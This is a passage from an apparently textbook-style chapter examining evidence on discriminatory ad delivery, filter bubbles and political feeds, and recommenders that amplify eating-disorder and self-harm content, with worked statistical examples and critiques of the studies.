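Both advertisements in each pair ran at the same time and targeted the same people, and each test was repeated on three audiences. If only qualifications mattered, both advertisements should have reached the same proportion of women. On Facebook, the advertisement for the employer with more women reached a significantly higher proportion of women in all nine tests.

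In those tests the researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to respond. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the differences were smaller but still significant in seven of nine tests. An employer's choice of objective can therefore increase the skew but doesn't fully explain it.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests found no significant difference, and the other was borderline. But LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, which was missing for 31% to 44% of views in the runs they break down. In one test, women made up 49% of the identifiable audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. With about 900 identifiable views, a gap that size could be due to chance, so LinkedIn may have had a modest skew that the audit was too small to detect.

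### The defence from real interest

The paired vacancies rule out differences in qualifications as the explanation on Facebook, but not differences in interest. Women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, and Facebook would then be showing people the jobs they are more likely to want. Few people would object to this for music. In Ali and colleagues' tests, an advertisement for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. They accept that the system may be working as intended in this case.

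The main reply is that people can't show interest in a vacancy they never see. Facebook might infer that someone doesn't want to work in a timber yard and withhold advertisements for jobs there, without the person or the employer knowing. Ali and colleagues contrast this with newspapers and television, where anyone curious about advertisements aimed at another group can buy the paper or watch the programme.

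Even if the predictions are right, the defence has a further problem, because an average difference in interest doesn't justify withholding an advertisement from the individuals who are interested. In the lorry-driver example, 20 of the 1,000 men and 15 of the 1,000 women would click. Those 15 women are as interested as the 20 men, but none of them sees the advertisement when every rival is worth 1.8 cents. Showing it to more women would cost the employer money, because many of them wouldn't be interested. For jobs and housing, that seems a smaller harm than never hearing of the opportunity.

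### The US settlement with Meta

American law forbids discrimination in job and housing advertisements but was not written for automated auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker explain that employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently on a prohibited basis, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. An auction that simply minimises costs looks more like disparate impact, which does not require intent to discriminate. Platforms have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which broadly protects them from liability for what others publish. Ali and colleagues argue that their results weaken this defence, because Facebook itself decides who sees an advertisement.

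The US government sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta chose who received these advertisements using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and gave up a tool that helped housing advertisers find people similar to an existing audience. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it later voluntarily extended to job and credit advertisements.

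VRS compares two proportions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements of any kind that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advertisement. The settlement calls the mismatch "variance", although it is not the statistical variance used to measure inequality between users:

variance = ½ · Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

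If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and a housing advertisement reaches 500 men and 375 women once each, the delivery ratios are 57% and 43%. The variance is 7%, the share of views that would have to move from men to women to match the eligible ratios. The settlement set variance limits of 10% and 5%, and specified how many advertisements had to meet each one. For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the variance had to be below 10% in 91.7% of advertisements for gender and 81% for race. This requirement is a form of independence, but it uses each group's share of recent advertising as the baseline, so a group that uses the platform less has a lower eligible ratio.

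While an advertisement is running, VRS repeatedly measures its variance and raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. In the example, raising the bid for women by a third would bring the number of women up to 500, while lowering the bid for men by a quarter would bring the number of men down to 375. Either change would reduce the variance to zero, but the second would do so by levelling down, which means reducing the number of men without increasing the number of women.

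Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure the variance, but the part of VRS that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or gender. It receives a numerical summary of the user and learns which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this works, the result is the same as using race and gender directly.

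An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify that Meta met the targets. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse checked Meta's sampling, estimates of race, counts of views and calculations. It worked from figures that Meta supplied and ran no test advertisements, so its five reports, issued between June 2023 and October 2024, are closer to a check of Meta's calculations than to an independent test of how Meta delivered advertisements.

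The Justice Department announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS in the same form.

### An outside test of the system

In 2025, Imana and colleagues published what they describe as the first fully independent test of VRS. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20, and declared one advertisement in each pair as housing so that Meta would apply VRS to it. The advertisements were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because leaving a real housing advertisement undeclared would have broken Meta's rules.

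VRS reduced the variance for race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance for gender had little room to improve because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

These figures probably make VRS look somewhat better than it is. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with VRS. They were therefore comparing those advertisements with their own average. The test shows that VRS made the audiences for different advertisements more alike, but not that it brought them to Meta's actual eligible ratios.

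VRS also reduced an advertisement's reach by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. For the hair product advertisement, which would normally reach mostly Black women, both of the groups being compared lost viewers in four of six tests. This is levelling down, although only for one product that is not an economic opportunity.

VRS had much less effect when the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement instead of a housing one. The share of Black viewers was 60–65% without VRS, 55–60% under the job and credit labels, and 43–44% under the housing label. This result comes from one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary extension was weaker than the system the settlement required.

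The settlement's targets also have gaps. They count views rather than people, so if the eligible audience is half men and half women, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as balanced. They also give small and large campaigns equal weight. Using data on 32,867 political advertisements, the researchers calculated that exempting the largest 19%, which the 81% target for race would allow, would leave out 78.9% of all views. They don't claim that Meta did this.

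Some of the lost reach seems avoidable. The researchers divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons with VRS, this reached more people in each group for the same money. Advertisers often can't do this themselves, because they don't know the make-up of their audience and, as Lambrecht and Tucker found, the platform may reject a job advertisement aimed at one gender. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates it already makes for VRS.

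### A ruling in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled against Meta over job advertisements, which the American settlement did not cover. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview published by Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026, Berty Bannor said the ruling established that Meta discriminates by gender when showing job advertisements. Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation that pursued the case.

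The case followed a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, using gender-neutral words and pictures. According to Bannor, Facebook still showed the ads selectively by gender. Ali and colleagues had collected the same kind of evidence in the US, but the American case ended in a settlement, whereas here the evidence contributed to a finding of discrimination.

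## Whether personalised feeds narrow what people see and believe

Critics of personalised news and social media fear that people stop seeing facts and opinions that don't fit their own, without knowing it. The internet activist Eli Pariser named this a filter bubble around 2010 and made the idea famous with a book and a talk in 2011. He had asked several friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the revolution there. One friend's first page of results prominently featured the revolution, while another's had no links about it. The journalist Jacob Weisberg later compared the results of identical searches by five associates with different political views and found only minor differences, but both tests were too small to be conclusive.

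### Variety, overlap and belief

Pariser's claim contains at least three predictions that researchers can test separately: each person sees less variety, different people see less in common, and people's beliefs become more extreme.

One measure of variety is the effective number of topics. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a person's reading on topic *i*, then

effective number of topics = exp( −Σ *p*ᵢ · ln *p*ᵢ )

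Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4, while someone who spends 70% of their reading on one topic and 10% on each of three others scores 2.6. The overlap between two people is the smaller of their two article counts for each topic, added up across all topics.

| Feed | Joe reads | Ann reads | Topics each | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same front page | 4 politics, 4 sport | 4 politics, 4 sport | 2 | 8 |
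| Personalised, broad | 2 each on sport, history, cars, chess | 2 each on opera, science, travel, cookery | 4 | 0 |
| One huge story | 8 on an election | 8 on an election | 1 | 8 |
| Personalised, narrow | 8 sport | 8 opera | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the shared front page with the broad personalised feed doubles the variety each person sees but leaves people with nothing in common in their feeds. When an election takes over both feeds, each person sees less variety but people have more in common. Only the narrow personalised feed is a filter bubble in terms of both variety and overlap, so measuring variety alone can't establish whether people are drifting apart.

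The table also leaves out political slant. Ann could read about immigration, taxes, guns and the climate, all from writers on one side, and still score 4. The table doesn't measure belief either, since people can read one-sided articles without changing their minds.

### What political feeds show people

People are partly responsible for how narrow their feeds are. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and report that a significant share of what people see on Facebook comes from like-minded sources. Algorithmic personalisation explains some of this, but not most of it.

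The clearest sign of a bubble in a ranked feed comes from *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), which compared the posts Twitter promoted with the politics of the people who saw them. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking made posts from far-left accounts they followed about 22% more visible, though with so few people the true figure could be from 5% to 43%. Posts from right-leaning accounts became about 11% less visible to them, but this could easily be due to chance.

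Other evidence suggests that feeds often show people things they dislike. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one. The political posts that the ranking selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side, for left- and right-leaning users alike. Users were less likely to say they wanted these posts, even though in Twitter's own tests people had spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline.

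Audits of YouTube have also produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe one that used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users towards ideologically extreme videos, although each recommendation was only slightly more extreme than the last. In another, automated accounts first copied the histories of real people who had watched extremist videos, then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too.

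### Whether X affects Democrats more

In August 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that X shows more "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, to Democrats (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). The paper it covered, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured something slightly different: whether the posts X promotes express the values its users say they hold.

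The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants used a standard questionnaire to rank 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, by personal importance. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their "For You" feeds, and a language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers could then estimate how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion.

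They compared this ranking of values with each person's own, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ *d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

Here *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values. Suppose Ann ranks just four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, rule-following. If the feed promotes them in the order tradition, rule-following, caring, nature, every rank differs by 2 and ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. ρ ranges from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical orders.

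| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.302), with no difference between the parties. By promoting some of those posts over others, X weakened that match, especially for Democrats, which is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble.

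Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the system would learn to show them more such posts. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers could link 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people to values, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65. Epstein told Gault that the cause could also be a larger supply of right-wing posts on X.

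The gap between the parties may have an even simpler explanation. The feed promoted rule-following, security and tradition most, and demoted caring and the protection of nature. If it did this equally for everyone, without adapting to individuals, it would still suit people who put tradition first better than people who put caring first. The gap appeared in both studies and seems real, but the study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

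### AI answers at *The Washington Post*

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at *The Washington Post* that measured both variety and overlap. It analysed 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's search box between October 1 and November 7, 2024. Of these, 26,639 saw an ordinary list of articles, and the other 10,922 saw a list below an AI-written answer that linked to up to five articles. The experiment compared two kinds of search and did not test a personalised feed.

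The researchers sorted the newspaper's articles into 58 topics. They defined shared information as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group. They counted an AI answer on the screen the same as an opened article.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| The same, counting opened articles only | 36.9% | 35.1% |
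| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

Readers with AI answers had more in common and also read more varied material, which was possible because they consumed more in total. Consumption per reader rose by 69% for shared information and 95% for everything else, so widely read topics made up a smaller share of the total. Like readers of Aftenposten's personalised front page, they also moved towards less popular material.

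These results depend heavily on how much an AI answer counts relative to an article. Answers supplied 98% of the increase in shared information but averaged roughly 120 words, while the typical article had well over 1,000. If an answer counted for a tenth of an article, the 69% increase would shrink to about 8%. An answer based on five articles also covers more topics than a single article, whether or not anyone reads it closely. When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, the variety of each person's reading did not change significantly, although the articles were on somewhat less popular topics. Sorting the archive into 72 topics instead of 58 cut the gain in effective topics from 0.97 to 0.32.

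Readers spent 58% more time on search pages, so they probably read at least some of the answers. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI search need not isolate readers from one another. Its results are averages over people identified only by a browser cookie, with no breakdown by party or age.

### Experiments on political beliefs

In the best-known early experiments, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) recounts that this changed what people saw but did not measurably change several political attitudes, including polarisation, over three months. The polarisation result matters because, if ranking had been pushing Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, the two shifts could have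 cancelled out in the average opinion but not in a measure of the distance between the parties.

#### A copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube so they could control its recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The final samples were 1,650, 1,679 and 2,715 Americans, whom the researchers divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives by their views on the issue.

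With the slanted system, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But the system had little effect on opinions, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions were in the third experiment, about the minimum wage, where it made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Exploratory analyses showed no differences by age, political interest, education or use of YouTube.

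These are good experiments, but the difference between the two systems was smaller than it seems. The slanted system based its recommendations on the last video chosen, so anyone who picked an opposing video was then offered three more from that side. If people chose at random, the chance of picking a video from their original side would be 75% for the first choice, then 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1%. The average is 61.7%, only about 12 points above the balanced system. Over four choices, that amounts to about half a video per person, so it isn't surprising that few people changed their minds.

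The fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the stronger claim that recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Participants were assigned a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect persuasion. The researchers also found that YouTube's real recommendations on these issues did not become more extreme, and that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

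These experiments took their recommendations from YouTube but did not use preference profiles or participants' own viewing histories. They therefore tested one-sided recommendations rather than ones closely tailored to each participant.

#### Switching X's ranking on and off

The strongest evidence that a real feed can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its ranked feed or its chronological feed, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could test switching the ranking on as well as off. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the same feed.

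| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that X's ranking promoted conservative posts, which led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. If so, the Facebook and Instagram experiments may have found nothing because they only switched the ranking off, after it had already had its effect. Differences between the platforms could also explain that result.

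Only 1,206 participants were using the chronological feed at the start. About half of them switched the ranking on, and the rest served as the comparison group. All of them had chosen not to use the default feed, so their reactions may not be typical of X's users.

The pattern also differs from the filter bubble Pariser predicted, in which liberals would become more liberal and conservatives more conservative. Here the average moved in one direction, and neither party loyalty nor affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other) changed significantly. The effect on opinions about the Trump investigations looks more like reinforcement. It was larger for the less widely held beliefs, which suggests to the researchers that it was concentrated among loyal Trump supporters.

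#### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of one kind of post, rather than switching a whole ranking system on or off, which changes many things at once. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, their software reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people as they browsed, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party either up or down. The study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

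Seeing fewer hostile political posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder. The effect was about two points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is small, but so was the intervention, which banned nobody and left people following the same accounts. The result suggests that the hostility of political posts affects how people feel about their opponents, an effect that researchers could not detect by only counting liberal and conservative posts.

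### What a few weeks can't settle

Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.002 a week on a scale from 0 to 1. After seven weeks the total is 0.014, too small for Liu and colleagues' experiments to detect reliably, since they needed an effect of at least 0.02 to 0.04. If none of the shift fades, the same feed moves the person by 0.52 in five years, about half the scale. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.02. A short experiment could hardly distinguish between these two cases. The University of St.Gallen, in its summary of the X experiment, notes that deep political identities may take far longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

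An average can also hide a few people who change a great deal. If 2% of users shift by 0.3 and everyone else stays the same, the average moves by only 0.006. The largest of Liu and colleagues' samples would contain about 54 such people. Comparing age groups or levels of political interest would reveal them only if one of those traits made them susceptible.

Randomised experiments miss any effect of ranking on what people publish. Clementson argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and what is available to everyone gradually changes. Some evidence of the reward comes from *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026), which reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress. Partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. If politicians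 respond by attacking more, people with chronological feeds will see the extra attacks too. Both groups in an experiment draw on the same supply of posts, so comparing them cannot detect this effect, however long the experiment lasts. But Petrova's report doesn't establish how much politicians have changed their behaviour in response to engagement.

Sceptics reply that one can defend almost any claim by saying the effect is too slow or too rare to observe. They argue that if recommendations were radicalising large numbers of people, a 23-minute session should show some trace of it. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in one journal and found a median exposure of only 101 seconds, yet many of those experiments changed opinions. This is a good argument against the more dramatic claims about YouTube, but a weaker one against an effect that is slow or confined to a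 small group.

Sceptics also question whether feeds isolate people more than the alternatives do. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones, so people may meet more disagreement online than among their friends and neighbours. Many people also choose one-sided news without a recommender. In browsing records from 50,000 active American news readers in 2013, social media and search increased political segregation, but people did most of their reading by going directly to mainstream news sites that leaned left or right.

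Contact with opposing views can increase polarisation. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites a field experiment on US Twitter in which seeing posts from the opposing party's opinion leaders had this effect. In another experiment, around Argentina's 2019 presidential debate, researchers encouraged Twitter users to interact with people who disagreed with them. Polarisation rose among users whose networks were politically segregated, while other users hardly reacted.

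## When a feed reinforces a harmful interest

Averages can hide how a recommender affects a small number of users. This matters even more when a feed shows videos about dieting, depression or self-harm, because the people who watch them most closely may be the most easily hurt. A recommender that learns from what people watch will show them more of these videos. This process, called preference reinforcement, strengthens an interest by repeatedly showing users more of what they have already reacted to. It suits someone who likes cookery, but it can keep someone who is ill watching harmful videos.

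### From one video to many

Suppose Ella, a 15-year-old who worries about her weight, scrolls through 40 short videos, one of which is about a crash diet. It upsets her, and she watches it to the end. The service logs a complete view, raises its estimate of how long she will watch similar videos, and shows her three the next day. She skips one and finishes the other two, and the service logs those two views as further evidence of interest. It also compares her with other users. If people who finish diet videos often finish videos about self-harm too, it will show her some of those, although she has never looked for them.

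Ella never pressed "like", and as Trattner points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (2026), people also finish videos that frighten them.

TikTok's feed seems to keep showing mental health videos for longer than videos on many other topics. *The Washington Post* analysed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users, 14.8 million videos in all, in an article also published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025). The reporters compared the number of videos on a topic among the 50 before a given video with the number among the 50 after it. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health.

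These figures imply a threshold. Suppose it takes *s* skips to cancel one full view, and Ella watches a share *w* of the videos on a topic in full and skips the rest. If the effects simply add up, the topic grows in her feed when

*w* > (1 − *w*)/*s*, or equivalently *w* > 1/(1 + *s*)

The threshold is 1/2.3 (43%) for cats and 1/3.2 (31%) for mental health. Ella could therefore skip two out of every three mental health videos and still get more of them.

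TikTok called the newspaper's method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. The analysis also can't prove that a single view caused what followed. Someone who watches a whole video about depression may be having a bad week, and may also be searching for the subject or lingering on related videos.

### How the average can rise while a few people suffer

The table shows a hypothetical service with 1,000 users that starts to follow watch time more closely. Twenty of the users have an eating disorder. Satisfaction is the score users would report on a scale from 0 to 10.

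| Measure | 980 other users | 20 users with an eating disorder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day, before | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Minutes a day, after | 62 | 80 | 62.4 |
| Satisfaction, before | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.98 |
| Satisfaction, after | 7.1 | 4.5 | 7.05 |

Both averages improve, and looking at the 20 users separately wouldn't help if the company measured minutes, because their minutes rise the most. Worst-group quality would reveal the harm only if the company asked people how satisfied they were and knew which users to compare. Few services know who has an eating disorder, and comparing girls with boys or teenagers with adults would average the 20 into a much larger group.

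### What test accounts reveal about the feed

Researchers can create accounts and control their behaviour to establish that lingering on videos changes a feed. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026. Half began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help or advice. Software then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, using a language model to recognise those about mental health. After about seven seconds on each video, some accounts stayed another 25 seconds if it was about mental health, some stayed only if it was not, and some always moved on.

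| Behaviour after the first day's search | Share of feed about mental health | Videos out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lingers on mental health videos | About 45% | 18 |
| Watches everything briefly | 16–20% | 6–8 |
| Lingers on everything else | 11–13% | 4–5 |

The accounts differed only in what the researchers made them do, so watching behaviour must have caused most of the difference between the first row and the last. Searching for help made little difference to the total. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. The reverse was true for those that had searched for help, though they still got some videos about suicide or self-harm.

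Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect even if the user then avoids the subject. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every account made such a search and none was compared with a new account that hadn't. The seven-second minimum may also have weakened avoidance, since a real person could swipe away in one second. The language model was only moderately accurate. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 65% for harmful videos in a check of 100 videos.

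The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, reports faster and more alarming changes in *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, for which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on TikTok. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*. The researchers scrolled for two hours on each of six accounts, pausing on and liking videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and received 6,781 recommendations in total. One account got self-harm content within five minutes. The group says that a quarter of the recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules by the second hour, and that suicide and self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold after the researchers simulated worsening anxiety. However, an increase that large can come from a very small starting number.

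A registered age seems to offer little protection. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner and more often than older accounts. Another audit, which Jamie and colleagues cite, found nearly identical rates for TikTok accounts registered to people under and over 18. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds The Reality of Teen Accounts* reports that four of five Instagram test accounts with default teen protections still got recommendations about body image and disordered eating.

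These tests used accounts run by software rather than by people with eating disorders, so none of them can show how many real people behave like the accounts or how the videos affect them.

### What vulnerable people actually see

Meta has data that outsiders lack. In 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta study in a report that Deccan Chronicle also ran, as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the content each teenager had seen over three months.

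For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, 10.5% of the content was "eating disorder adjacent", meaning that it prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. The figure for the others was 3.3%. A broader set of material, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others did. Across all 1,149 teenagers, the eating-disorder figure averages about 4.7%, so reporting only the average would conceal the 223 teenagers' much higher exposure.

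Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether Instagram made the teenagers feel worse or teenagers who already felt bad sought this material out. The percentages also cover everything the teenagers saw on Instagram, which presumably includes posts from accounts they chose to follow. The study is therefore good evidence that vulnerable teenagers see more of this content, but weak evidence about how much of the difference the recommender causes.

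The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The tools screened for posts that broke the rules, and most of this material didn't. A feed that relies on such tools can't limit how often it repeats the themes they miss.

Outside researchers have found a similar pattern by asking people to donate their data. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. The feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance videos, 335% more dieting videos and 142% more exercise videos, according to figures quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. A review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, notes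 that the difference did not depend on which videos people had liked. It could still have depended on other behaviour, such as watching a dieting video twice without liking it.

In June 2026, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, examined whether people who get videos about recovery are spared the harmful ones. They are not. The 42 participants, all with diagnosed eating disorders, received an average of 5,871 videos in a month, of which 139 had hashtags about recovery and 39 had hashtags promoting eating disorders. People who got more of one kind also got more of the other. The rank correlation was 0.91, and still 0.81 after allowing for how much each person used TikTok. (The number of participants and the share with anorexia match those of the 2024 study, so this may be the same group of people rather than independent confirmation.)

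One explanation is that both kinds of video hold the same person's attention, so a system that predicts attention recommends them together. Another is that the labels are unreliable. Half of the 250 recovery posts the researchers watched contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts or "before and after" pictures. Someone who deliberately watches recovery videos to improve their feed may therefore be training it to show them harmful ones.

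### Whether the videos make people worse

A feed that concentrates distressing videos on distressed people is troubling in any case, but the evidence on whether it makes them more ill is much weaker. Griffiths and colleagues' 2026 study detected no link between symptoms and the number of either kind of video. But with 42 people, it could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.41 or more, so it would probably have missed a modest effect.

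Surveys are much larger, but they depend on what people remember and believe. In the 2025 OxWell survey of pupils in England aged 11 to 18, about a third had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Two thirds of those pupils said it had appeared in their feeds or as a suggestion while browsing (Hedrih, 2026, *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*). Exposure was more common among pupils who were lonely or had poorer mental health, and these problems could be a cause of the exposure, an effect of it, or both.

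*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed more than 5,000 people, 83% of whom had seen self-harm content they had not searched for. About 35% said such content worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved it, and 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. Among those with a history of self-harm, 77% said they had harmed themselves more severely as a result of seeing it. About 95% of the respondents had such a history, so the figures don't describe social media users in general.

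Some people also get help. In an Australian survey of 3,549 people, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, exposure worsened most people's mood, yet many respondents, especially young ones, used social media to look for support. Amy Russell, one of the TikTok users in the *Post*'s analysis, recognised herself in videos about ADHD and went to a doctor, who diagnosed it, and the treatment changed her life for the better. She complains that the videos kept coming afterwards and became less trustworthy. A service that removed the whole subject would have spared her those later videos, but she would also have missed the ones that led her to see a doctor.

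In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people in the UK with experience of disordered eating about feeds that reinforce a harmful interest. Interviews like these make the harm believable and show how it feels, but they can't establish how common it is.

An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Showing self-harm videos to randomly chosen teenagers would be unethical, but a platform could randomly reduce repetition for half of its users and ask all users how they were doing. Outside researchers might run a smaller version with volunteers, much as Piccardi and colleagues reordered hostile political posts on X, although TikTok's phone app is harder to alter than a web page. Georgia Tech (2026) is leading a multi-year study of TikTok's recommendations and mental health with data from more than 10,000 adolescents, which should at least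 help researchers see whether exposure or distress comes first.

### Measuring whether recommenders amplify sensitive subjects

Researchers who want to compare algorithms need data that record both people's tastes and what is upsetting about each item. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) provides two such datasets. The first joins 22.9 million MovieLens ratings of 32,604 films to warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a site where people vote on whether a film contains any of 137 things, such as gore or the death of an animal. A film gets a warning if at least 75% of the votes are yes. The second covers 306,111 stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with 45.9 million "kudos" (likes) and 36 types of warning.

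Their measure, Warning Amplification, compares a user's recommendations with the same user's history:

amplification = (share of list with the warning / share of history with the warning) − 1

If 10% of the films Ella liked contain an animal's death and 15% of her recommended films do, the amplification is 50%. If only 6% of the recommended films do, it is −40%.

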